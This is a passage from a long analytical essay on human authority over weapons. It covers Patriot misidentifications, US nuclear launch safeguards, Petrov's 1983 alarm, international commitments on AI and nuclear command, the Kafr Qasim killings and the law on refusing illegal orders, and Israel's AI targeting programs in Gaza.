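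After the 1991 war, the Army reduced its crews' experience and training. It taught them rote drills, and its personnel practices reassigned soldiers before they became proficient. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if someone at the console has the power to stop it. He had warned about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he was not a neutral judge of the accidents. But the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

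*Machine Failing* is more sceptical about expertise, and argues that even experienced crews would have had too little time and information to overrule the system. It also argues that the Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, should have involved operators much earlier in the design. The Tornado shootdown supports the first point, since a skilled crew would still have faced a wrong label, a silent transponder and a one-minute limit. Hawley makes a similar criticism of how the Army develops weapons, so the disagreement is mainly about how much training could achieve without better design.

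Two incidents in Riggs's report suggest that crews could sometimes overrule the software. About 100 miles south of the battery that shot down White, another battery saw the second F/A-18 change from an unknown aircraft into a missile on its screen. It was ordered to launch, but its officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. The next day, the battery that had killed White saw fifteen missiles at once and lost contact with the command centre. Its officers had authority to fire but held back because they no longer trusted the system. The first crew was farther from the front and had more time, and fifteen simultaneous missiles were easier to doubt than one. Both cases show that a crew's readiness to question the screen can matter, though neither shows that expertise would have saved White.

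### When there is no time to ask

The main objection to requiring a superior's approval is that a real missile may arrive before the approval does. The MIT OpenCourseWare presentation gives flight times of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and six to seven for another. A crew has less time than that to decide, because its radar must first detect and track the missile, and the interceptor needs time to reach it. Once a battery has a firm track, it may have only seconds to fire.

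Hawley accepts this point. He writes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for Air Force approval, and that the rule adopted after White's death in effect removed Patriot from combat. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the coalition, so it remained unknown how much harm the rule would have done in a real attack. Hawley also supports highly automated fire against salvos too large for a crew to handle.

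This is a strong argument for delegating engagement authority to the battery, and sometimes for letting the software fire. It is a weaker argument against a quick check by the crew, such as looking at the target's speed. But if the missile is real, even the delay from that check could get people killed, and the batteries nearest the front, which are most likely to need automatic fire, also have the least time to check.

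## Nuclear weapons: one person orders, several must act

Patriot crews need engagement authority at the console because they may have only seconds to fire. Nuclear-armed states also expect to have little time, but they reserve the authority to use nuclear weapons for their top leadership and try to prevent anyone below from using them without authorization. The United States has published enough to show how its system works, though some details remain secret and the public descriptions of others are decades old.

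### The power to order

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this "sole authority" to a 1948 policy paper, NSC-30, which left the decision to "the Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required". The president may consult military advisers, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) explains that he does not need their agreement or that of Congress, and that the advisers must transmit and carry out his order. General John Hyten, who led the command in charge of US nuclear forces, told senators in 2016 that his job was to give advice.

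One reason for this rule is speed. *The President and Nuclear Weapons*, a report from the Washington non-profit NTI, attributes the procedures to the Cold War threat of a sudden Soviet attack. Another reason is to keep military officers from starting a nuclear war on their own. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* lists sole authority as one of the measures against rogue commanders.

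The president has engagement authority over nuclear weapons but cannot fire them himself. He proves his identity to a military command centre with a code, and officers there turn his decision into a coded message to the crews of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. The crews, who have no authority to order a launch themselves, compare the message with codes they already hold and then launch.

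### Locks, pairs and votes

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. On 6 June 1962, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks for all US nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands in Europe. Allied aircraft and missiles carried some of these weapons, which American custodians guarded. According to the National Security Archive, US officials worried about an ally seizing a weapon and about "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

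Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out four possible aims for the locks, from the easiest to the hardest:

- Stop a single deranged person from using a weapon.
- Meet the legal and political requirements of US control.
- Prevent American or allied troops from using weapons without authority during a crisis or a battle.
- Make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that has seized it.

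Wiesner thought existing measures had already at least partly achieved the first aim, and that the locks would make protection against a deranged individual "probably decisive". He thought they would also deter unauthorised use by troops. He did not think they could fully achieve the last aim unless engineers found a way to make a weapon destroy itself when someone tampered with it.

He also pointed out that any level of command could hold the numbers. If headquarters gave them to the American custodian beside the weapon, control would return to what it had been before the locks. A lock therefore only enforces a division of authority. Someone still has to decide who gets the numbers, and can later pass them further down the chain of command.

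When weapons need approval from headquarters, an enemy who destroyed headquarters could in theory leave every unit still waiting for a code unable to fire. Wiesner considered this risk manageable because headquarters already needed a working channel to send the order to fire.

This fear of losing contact may have weakened a later lock. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for the Minuteman, the US land-based nuclear missile, said the Air Force had kept the missiles' unlock code at eight zeros for years. The Air Force denied ever using that code. A 1973 manual told crews to leave their code switches at eight zeros under normal conditions. This fits Blair's claim, but the zeros could have been just the switches' resting position rather than the code. If Blair was right, the lock gave almost no protection against the crews themselves.

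The two-person rule applies to people who work near the weapons. Two authorised people must be present for certain tasks, each able to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. This stops a single officer who has gone mad, taken a bribe or misread a message. It fails if the two conspire, or if they share a false belief, as several members of the Vincennes crew did.

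The Minuteman missile system adds a check between launch centres. In the usual public account, five underground centres, each with a crew of two, share control of a squadron of fifty missiles. When two centres send a launch command, the missiles fire. A command from only one centre starts a delay, during which the other centres can cancel it. If an attack had destroyed the other centres, a single surviving centre could still launch the missiles after the delay.

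### A valid order can still be unlawful

The vote makes a rogue launch very hard but does little to help officers who object to a real order. Suppose that one officer in 1,000 would try to launch without an order, that each decides independently, and that the other crews always cancel a lone vote. The probability that both officers in a given centre would go rogue is then one in a million. A launch needs two such centres out of five. There are ten possible pairs, so the probability of a rogue launch is about 10 × (1/1,000,000)², or one in 100 billion. This estimate ignores the codes, which would make a rogue launch even harder.

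Suppose the president sends a valid but unlawful order, and one officer in ten would refuse it. A centre fails to vote if either officer refuses, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The launch is blocked only if at least four of the five centres fail to vote, which has a probability of 5 × 0.19⁴ × 0.81 + 0.19⁵, or about 0.55 percent. The missiles would therefore launch more than 99 percent of the time.

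These figures are invented, and real officers would not decide independently. Conspirators would coordinate, while crews who received the same valid message would expect one another to obey. The calculation still shows that a launch requires only a few people to agree, while preventing one requires many to refuse. Even if a whole squadron refused, the president could send the order to other squadrons, submarines or bombers.

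The codes do not prevent a wrongful order either, because they only establish where it came from. If a president ordered a surprise nuclear attack on the capital of a country at peace with the United States, the order would pass authentication just as an order to retaliate would. Locks, paired keys and votes keep anyone else from using the president's authority, but they do not limit how the president uses it.

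Any check on lawfulness has to come from people, and the advisers who speak to the president are better placed to make it than the crews. Hyten said in 2017 that he would tell a president if an order was illegal and that they would then work out a lawful option. This is a safeguard if the president asks for advice and listens to it, but he doesn't have to ask, and he can remove an adviser who objects.

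The Council on Foreign Relations notes that current reform proposals aim to prevent an unwise first strike, whereas earlier safeguards aimed to prevent an unauthorised one. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, for example, propose that the defense secretary certify that an order to strike first is genuine and the attorney general certify that it is legal. The president would need both officials to agree, though he would have appointed them. Supporters of sole authority worry that any such step could slow a response or make an enemy doubt that it would come. That worry has less force when no attack is under way and there is time to consult.

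### Harold Hering's question

In 1973, Harold Hering, a US Air Force major who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, was training to be a Minuteman launch officer. President Richard Nixon was depressed about the Watergate scandal at the time. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, Hering asked his teacher after class how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. He had assumed that some check kept one man from launching on a whim.

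According to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), he also asked how he could know that an order was lawful. Launch officers could answer neither question, because they do not learn why the president sent an order or what advice the president received.

Missile crews' training concentrated on carrying out the launch procedure. *Appendix 4.1 Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (2016) describes two to three months of classes and simulator sessions, in which crews practised the steps until they were highly proficient. According to Slate, the Air Force also screened crews for psychological reliability and expected to weed out trainees who asked questions. The Slate writer is openly scornful of this screening, so his description is not neutral.

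The Air Force took Hering off the course and told him he did not need to know the answer to do his job. He had received no order, let alone refused one, but a board of officers then recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership, and his career ended.

The Air Force had a serious argument against asking crews to judge each order. Two officers underground cannot investigate a crisis in the minutes available, and an enemy might be tempted to attack if it thought American crews would stop to debate their orders. But this doesn't justify refusing to tell crews whether anyone else had judged the order. The honest answer, that the president needed nobody's consent, would not have reassured Hering. He would also still have faced the problem that soldiers have a legal duty to refuse some orders, which the next section covers.

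### Stanislav Petrov's alarm

Sole authority makes the launch decision depend heavily on the information that reaches the president or his foreign counterparts. Under a policy of launch on warning, a state fires its missiles once its sensors detect an attack, before the incoming missiles can destroy them. A false alarm could therefore lead to an authorised launch even if every lock and key worked correctly. The National Security Archive (2019) describes decades of criticism of launch on warning, much of it from Blair, and notes that the Minuteman force stayed on high alert after the Cold War.

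Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, dealt with such an alarm on 26 September 1983. He was the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The computer indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that he expected a real attack to begin with far more than five missiles, that ground radar had not confirmed any, and that he did not trust the new satellite system. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had registered on the satellites as rocket flames.

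Petrov had no launch key and no authority to order or veto a strike. His power resembled what the US Air Force calls identification authority, because he reported what the sensor signal meant. His sensors were wrong, unlike those of the Vincennes crew, and he corrected the error before it reached anyone who could act on it.

It is hard to establish that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though popular accounts often credit him with it. Russia's mission to the United Nations argued in 2006 that no single person could have started or prevented one, because the decision to retaliate required confirmation from several kinds of sensor. If so, Soviet leaders might have waited for the radars and dismissed the alarm themselves. But missiles from America take about half an hour to arrive, and radar can detect them only late in their flight. By calling the alarm false at the start, Petrov spared the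 leaders from spending much of that half hour believing an attack might be under way. He was not certain he was right, and later put the odds at about even.

### What "human control" covers

If software takes over Petrov's job, a human leader can still make the final decision but will depend on a machine's interpretation of the sensors. Existing commitments on AI mostly concern that final decision. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments find it fairly easy to disavow AI that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing it.

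The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, states as US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The policy also protects the functioning of the weapons and the checks that show whether an order is genuine. It sets no penalty and assigns nobody to check compliance. The Senate's proposed ban on AI launch decisions would go further.

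US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed on shorter wording on 16 November 2024, affirming the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser called this the first such statement by the two countries.

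A year later, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. The resolution also quotes a joint British and French policy whose wording about decisions is broader. The table compares what each text covers.

| Commitment | What people must control | Early-warning sensors |
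|---|---|---|
| US defence act, Section 1638 | The steps that carry out a president's decision | Named only as something AI could strengthen |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not mentioned |
| Britain and France | All actions critical to "informing and executing" the decision | Not named, but a warning informs the decision |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Command, control and communications systems | Not named; covered if they count as part of those systems |

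The British and French policy is the clearest of the four on a job like Petrov's because it includes the word "informing". The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy used similar language, promising a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions. Mondaq's *Lawmakers Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* described Section 1638 as affirming that policy, including for actions that "inform" the president, but the enacted statement of policy refers only to carrying out his decisions. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, supports the narrower reading in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, which says the provision allows AI in early warning but reserves the final authorisation for humans.

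The UN resolution is not binding, and the states with nuclear weapons did not support it. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. Britain and France already had a policy of keeping humans in control, so their votes are poor evidence that they want AI to make launch decisions. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, sees the opposition of nuclear-armed states as a sign of their concern about outside regulation.

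Newer statements are broader but less precise. China's account of a September 2026 meeting between Xi and Donald Trump states that AI must stay under human control. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares this with the 2024 formula and notes that the agreed US-China dialogue has no means of enforcement or verification. India told a UN debate in October that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

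Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said they agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes. He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Unlike the first standard, the second would leave room for autonomy in minor actions. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had urged cooperation to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

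On the same day, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, jointly declared that a nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that they set no timetable. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) quotes passages of the declaration and discusses them line by line, and none of those passages mentions AI.

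The difference between these formulas would matter in a repeat of 1983. Suppose software reads the satellite data and alerts the president, with no analyst in between, that five missiles are on their way. If he decides to retaliate and human crews carry out his order, the procedure meets the Biden–Xi formula and also seems to satisfy Section 1638. Under the British and French wording, a person would have to be involved in the warning as well, but that person might only watch a screen.

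The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports a proposal to deal with this ambiguity. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the United States and China to share a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. The article also cites Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

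Keeping AI out of early warning could also be a mistake. The Soviet computer raised a false alarm without modern AI, and better software might have recognised the reflected sunlight. Unlike the computer, Petrov could compare the alarm with the radar and with what he knew about how a real attack would look. A rule that protects his role would have to give the human analyst separate evidence and the authority to report that the software is wrong.

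## Refusing an order: Kafr Qasim, 1956, and the law since

In 1958 an Israeli military court convicted eight border policemen over the killing of Arab villagers who had broken a curfew they had not heard of. The court held that a soldier must refuse an obviously illegal order, which partly answers the question Harold Hering later asked about how a launch officer could know that an order was lawful. Several officers had received the same order on the day of the killings and most did not carry it out, so the case also provides some evidence about the conditions in which people refuse.

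### The curfew

Kafr Qasim had just under 2,000 residents and lay a few hundred metres from Israel's border with Jordan. The villagers were Israeli citizens, but they lived under a military government that imposed a nightly curfew. On 29 October 1956, the day Israel attacked Egypt in the Sinai, Colonel Issachar Shadmi, who commanded the local army brigade, moved the start of the curfew from 10 p.m. to 5 p.m. The village got half an hour's notice, according to Akevot, an Israeli research institute that has published many of the case documents with the historian Adam Raz. Labourers working elsewhere did not learn of the change.

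Shadmi gave the order in person to Major Shmuel Malinki, who commanded a border police battalion. Malinki testified that he asked what to do about people who came home late without knowing of the curfew, and that Shadmi replied with an Arabic phrase used of the dead, meaning "God have mercy on him". Shadmi denied that they had discussed returning workers. Malinki then told his officers to shoot anyone who broke the curfew.

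Lieutenant Gavriel Dahan's platoon carried out the order at the entrance to Kafr Qasim. For about an hour, his men shot villagers as they returned from work. One survivor, Jamal Farij, recalled arriving in a truck with 28 passengers. He said they asked whether the policemen wanted to see their identity cards, but the policemen did not and opened fire.

Published death tolls vary depending on who is included. Akevot counts 49 people killed, 47 in the village and two in nearby Taybeh and Tira. The villagers count 51, including the unborn child of a woman who was eight months pregnant and an old man whose heart stopped hours after his grandson was killed. The Conversation's *Remembering the Palestinians murdered at Kafr Qasim six decades ago* places all 49 deaths in Kafr Qasim, which is probably a simplification, and reports that 23 of the dead were children.

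### The officers who held their fire

Sources also disagree about how many officers disobeyed. +972 Magazine's *‘Bad apple’ narrative still rotten 57 years after Kafr Qasim Massacre* counts eight officers, of whom only Dahan carried out the order. The Conversation counts three units, two of which ignored the order. The counts may refer to different levels of the battalion, but in both, most of the officers or units did not carry out the order.

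They seem to have refused quietly. One commander, Yehuda Frankental, disregarded the order on his own initiative. Another, Haim Levy, left the decision to his platoon commanders. A speaker in an oral history recorded by Web of Stories says local commanders realised that the farmers knew nothing of the curfew and escorted them home. He did not witness this but heard about it after the war. He also calls Kafr Qasim the only exception, but there were deaths in Taybeh and Tira too.

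The officers who held their fire could see who was coming down the road, and they had a moment between receiving the order and having to apply it. They needed no legal training or secret information to decide. Their conduct counted against Dahan at his trial because it undermined his claim that he had no choice.

Some men in the battalion may not have seen the order as obviously criminal. In trial transcripts quoted by Middle East Eye, one man testified that he had thought it reasonable at the time but had since come to find it unreasonable. This is a problem for any test that depends on an order being obviously criminal. Fear of war, and a habit of treating Arab citizens as a hostile population, could make a murderous order look like a harsh security measure.

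### The black flag

The judgment established the doctrine of the manifestly unlawful order in Israeli military law, according to *Black Flag at a Crossroads* (2013), a scholarly article on the trial. The presiding judge, Benjamin Halevy, wrote that such an order has a warning flying over it "like a black flag" and that its illegality "pierces the eye and revolts the heart". A soldier need not examine the legality of every order, and may not disobey one just because he feels something is wrong with it. But if the violation is plain to anyone whose eyes and conscience work normally, he must disobey, and he is criminally liable if he does not.

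Kafr Qasim involved both an ordinary illegality and a manifest one. Under the emergency regulations, only the military governor could impose a curfew, and Halevy found that Shadmi had changed the hours by word of mouth, without legal authority. A policeman at a roadblock could hardly have known that, but even without knowing it he could see that he should not shoot a family on its way home from the fields.

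The court applied this standard to officers as well as to the men who fired, making it a crime to pass on a criminal order. According to JTA's *Military Tribunal Terms Shooting Order in Kfar Kassem Illegal*, it held that Malinki, as a veteran soldier, should have refused Shadmi's directive, and that he had made it worse by extending it to women and children.

The sentences ranged from seven to 17 years. According to Time's *Israel Day of Atonement*, Halevy's main reason for not imposing life imprisonment was that none of the eight had "initiated the order". An appeal court reduced Malinki's term to 14 years and the terms of Dahan and Shalom Ofer, a squad commander, to ten. Further reductions and pardons followed, and all eight were free by November 1959.

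Shadmi, the brigade commander, stood trial separately. The court acquitted him of all charges connected with the killings. It convicted him only of changing the curfew without the governor's written permission, an illegality that a soldier could not have noticed, and fined him ten Israeli cents.

Nobody has settled what Shadmi said. A commission appointed by the prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, preferred Shadmi's account to Malinki's and declined to explain why. A ministerial committee later found no evidence that the order came from above Shadmi. Raz disputes the official version and links the killings to Operation Mole, a secret plan to expel Arab residents of the area if war broke out with Jordan. Transcripts released in 2022 include testimony that company commanders heard about such a plan beforehand. The courts had to rely on the memories of men trying to avoid prison to determine who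 had authorised the shooting.

### Duty, right and protection

People often use "the right to refuse an illegal order" to refer to three separate rules. A duty to refuse means the law can punish a soldier for obeying, while a right to refuse means the law lets him disobey. The third rule, protection from punishment, can cover someone who obeyed in good faith or someone who refused. The table shows how four bodies of law handle these questions.

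| Law | When a soldier must refuse | When a soldier may refuse | Who has protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | The order is manifestly unlawful | The same orders | Those who refuse such an order; those who obey an unlawful order that is not manifestly so |
| United States | The order is clearly illegal | Any unlawful order, at the soldier's own risk | Those who refuse, if a court agrees that the order was unlawful; those who obey without knowing it was unlawful, if an ordinary person would not have known either |
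| Germany | Obeying would be a crime | The order violates human dignity or serves no official purpose | Those who refuse such orders; those who obey, unless they recognised the crime or it was obvious from what they knew |
| Rome Statute | No general rule | No general rule | Some of those who obeyed an order to commit a war crime |

Israeli law still follows the 1958 judgment. According to the legal magazine *JUSTICE*, a soldier who obeys a manifestly unlawful order has no defence, and one who disobeys such an order does not commit the military offence of disobedience.

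In the United States, Article 90 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes wilful disobedience of a superior commissioned officer's lawful command. The maximum penalty in wartime is death. Article 92 covers disobedience of lawful regulations and other lawful orders. The right to refuse exists because these articles require obedience only to lawful orders. But the Manual for Courts-Martial lets a court infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and warns that disobedience is "at the peril of the subordinate". The inference does not apply to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime.

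The same manual gives a defence to people who obeyed an order, unless they knew it was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. An American court applied a similar standard to Charles Keenan, a Marine private who shot a Vietnamese man on a corporal's order. It held that obedience does not excuse an act that a person of ordinary sense would recognise as illegal.

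These rules favour obedience whenever an order's legality is unclear. If only a specialist could tell that an order is unlawful, a soldier who obeys it has a defence, but one who refuses it will be convicted unless the military judge agrees that it was unlawful, however sincere the soldier's belief. Michael New, an Army medic, took that risk in 1995 when he refused to wear United Nations insignia for a deployment to Macedonia. He argued that the order was illegal, but the judge ruled it lawful, and New received a bad-conduct discharge.

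Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, applies only to people accused of an international crime. They can use an order as a defense if they were legally obliged to obey it, they did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. The article does not protect a soldier whose own army prosecutes him for refusing an order.

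Germany's rule gives the most protection to a soldier who refuses an order. Section 11 of its Soldiers Act forbids soldiers to obey an order if doing so would be a crime, whether or not the crime is obvious. It also lets them refuse orders that violate human dignity or have no official purpose. But a soldier who refuses an order because he wrongly believes it falls into one of those two groups escapes responsibility only if he could not have avoided the mistake and could not reasonably have been expected to file a complaint instead.

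A German court has gone beyond these rules in a case about software. In 2003, Major Florian Pfaff refused to keep working on a military software project because he feared it could support the war in Iraq. A military court demoted him. In 2005, the Federal Administrative Court cleared him because Germany's constitution protects freedom of conscience. Pfaff was very far from any target and would probably have lost under a test of manifest illegality.

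### The American dispute of 2025 and 2026

On 2 September 2025 US forces destroyed a boat in the Caribbean, killing 11 people. The Trump administration said the boat was carrying drugs from Venezuela, and many more strikes followed. The administration claimed the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Many legal scholars replied that the people on the boats were criminal suspects, whom the military had no right to kill.

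On 18 November six Democratic members of Congress with military or intelligence backgrounds posted a video addressed to people in those services. In it, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, said "you can refuse illegal orders." The lawmakers also told viewers that they "must" refuse such orders. US law recognises both a right and a duty to refuse, although the duty covers a narrower set of orders.

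The video named no particular order, and a writer for Military.com criticised it for giving troops no examples and no account of the process. The criticism is fair, because a general reminder does not help someone decide whether a specific strike is illegal. In the boat strikes, for example, whether an armed conflict existed was a question for lawyers, and the government's own lawyers had approved the campaign. A junior operator would therefore have found it very hard to show that an order to fire was manifestly unlawful.

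Later that month, news organisations reported an event that came closer to meeting the black flag test. They said that during the first attack US forces had fired again and killed two survivors clinging to the wreck. The Pentagon's law of war manual gives firing on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. The White House said the commander had acted lawfully to make sure the boat was destroyed.

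President Trump called the lawmakers' statements seditious and "punishable by DEATH". Prosecutors tried to charge all six under a law against counselling insubordination in the armed forces, but a grand jury declined to indict them in February 2026. Hegseth also censured Kelly and began proceedings that could have cut his retired rank and pension. The other five faced no such action because they draw no military retirement pay (CBS News, *Judge blocks Pentagon from downgrading Sen. Mark Kelly's military rank, pay*, 2026).

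Kelly sued, and on 12 February Judge Richard Leon blocked the Pentagon from punishing him while the case continues. Leon accepted that serving personnel have weaker free-speech rights because armed forces need discipline. Bowden reports in *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s plan to punish Mark Kelly* that Leon found no court had ever extended those limits to people who had left active service.

The Pentagon appealed. Its lawyer argued that the Constitution does not protect officers, even retired ones, who urge disobedience to lawful orders, according to The Daily Record's *Appeals court weighs Pentagon bid to punish Senator Mark Kelly* (2026). Kelly had spoken of illegal orders, so the argument depends on reading the video as an attack on lawful operations. The Supreme Court's decision in *Parker v. Levy* (1974) gives the government some support. Courthouse News' *Pentagon bid to censure Mark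 Kelly takes heavy fire at DC Circuit* describes it as limiting what commissioned officers may say to encourage soldiers to refuse combat orders. The case concerned an Army doctor who was still serving.

At the hearing on 7 May, two of the three appeal judges seemed likely to side with Kelly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* (2026). One of them, Florence Pan, acknowledged that retirees might fall under a standard between those for civilians and serving troops. But the government had argued only that they were equal to serving troops, the magazine Reason (2026) reports. Seventy-three former admirals, generals and service secretaries filed a brief that warned of retirees being afraid to speak.

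In mid-September, RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026) described Leon's order as still in force and the appeal as open. RadarOnline is a celebrity news site, so this is weak evidence of the case's status.

These rulings concern what a retired officer may say in public. A serving soldier who repeated Kelly's words to his unit could not rely on the rulings. They also do not decide whether the boat strikes were legal, or whether a serving drone operator could have refused to take part.

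### The case for obedience

Armed forces have good reasons for making refusal risky. A platoon that stops to argue under fire can lose people who would have lived if it had moved at once. When a soldier refuses, the harm often falls on others who were counting on his guns or his radar. His superiors may also know things he doesn't. A building that looks like a school to a gunner may be one the enemy emptied and turned into a command post, and there may be no time to tell him.

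Another argument is that elected leaders control armed forces through orders, so officers who follow only the orders they approve of take some of that control for themselves. That can favour a bad cause as easily as a good one. For example, an officer who believed an election had been stolen might sincerely regard the winner's orders as illegal.

A presumption of lawfulness protects subordinates too. If soldiers had to judge every order correctly, a private could go to prison for missing a point on which lawyers disagree. The manifest-illegality test requires soldiers to refuse only orders that are obviously unlawful.

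These arguments are weakest in cases like Kafr Qasim. No one was attacking Dahan's platoon, the villagers were citizens of his own country, and the officers who held their fire caused no reported military harm. But the arguments explain why legal systems set such a high threshold for refusing an order, and a high threshold poorly suits people who work with weapons through a screen.

### What an operator of an AI-equipped weapon can refuse

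Dahan's men saw the people they shot, whereas the Patriot lieutenant whose battery destroyed the Tornado in 2003 saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile. Firing at such a missile in self-defence is lawful, so the illegality test gave the lieutenant no grounds to refuse the order, even though the identification was false. Permission to hold fire because of doubt, without having to claim that anyone had broken the law, could have helped. The Patriot officers who examined the flight data of the second F/A-18 before acting on an order to launch used that kind of discretion.

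Under German law, a subordinate's guilt depends on what was obvious from the circumstances known to him, and other systems reach a similar result through their rules on mistakes of fact. This is fair to the operator, but an operator whose display shows less can be blamed for less and has less basis to refuse. If a screen replaces video of a truck full of farm workers with a red square labelled "hostile vehicle", the operator loses the kind of evidence on which most of Malinki's officers acted.

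Someone who only activates a system may never receive an order about a particular target, but he can still judge the rule the system will follow. Suppose the 1956 curfew order were stored as an instruction to fire at anyone outdoors in this village after 5 p.m. The instruction would be manifestly illegal before anyone walked into view, and the person told to switch it on would have to refuse. But the limits that the major set for her loitering munition were lawful on their face, so an operator told to launch it would have had no ground for refusal, even though it later dived on a hospital courtyard.

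After activation, the duty to stop an unlawful attack matters more than the duty to refuse an order. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified, requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, even without a new order. But whether this is apparent again depends on what information reaches the operator.

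Another problem is that errors can be rare in each case but frequent overall. Suppose software labels targets correctly 98 percent of the time, and an operator must approve 200 of them in a month. Each order is very probably lawful, so none has a black flag over it. Yet he should expect about four wrong approvals, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 98 percent. An operator who objects to this error rate is objecting to a policy, but the law on refusing orders was written for single acts. He would need a way to report the error rate to someone with the authority to suspend the system.

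Automation also changes how many people can refuse an order. By +972 Magazine's count, the 1956 order passed through eight officers, and seven of them stopped it. If one headquarters had instead sent it to machines in every village, those seven officers would not have been there to refuse, though some researchers now propose machines that could refuse orders themselves. But a stored order would have left a written record with a name and a time, so Shadmi and Malinki could not have spent two years disputing what one had said to the other.

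## AI target lists in Gaza: who approves a strike

After the Hamas-led attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli military bombed Gaza with the help of software that proposed what and whom to attack. Officers approved the strikes and aircrews carried them out, so the two best-known programs, Gospel and Lavender, are decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons. A proposal in the US House of Representatives directly addresses such systems. Most public information about how officers used the programs comes from unnamed soldiers, and the military denies much of it.

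### What went in and what came out

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings to attack. The military announced in November 2023 that it was using the system to produce targets quickly. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a joint investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, drew on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They said Gospel processed more data than tens of thousands of intelligence officers could, and that its recommendations included the private homes of suspected militants. The file on each home gave the number of civilians an attack would probably kill.

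Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day in 2021. Israel's bombing also sped up, from 1,500 targets in 11 days in 2021 (about 136 a day) to 15,000 in the first 35 days of the new war (about 429 a day). Gospel may explain only part of that increase, because +972 Magazine's sources said commanders had also relaxed the limits on civilian deaths, which opened more homes to attack. The military claimed that the system reduced civilian casualties, but critics called that claim unproven, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

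The Lavender program lists people as suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 for the same two publications, relying on six intelligence officers who had served in the war. According to *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), the program analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It scored almost every person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. Its developers gave it data on known members, and it searched for other people with similar traits. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as suspects.

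The officers did not list all the traits. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's main signals-intelligence unit, suggested traits that a similar machine could use, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. These are weak evidence in wartime, when civilians also lose phones and move house. One of Abraham's sources said the training data had included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A program trained on such examples would tend to mark other civil servants too. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four of the military's digital tools in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

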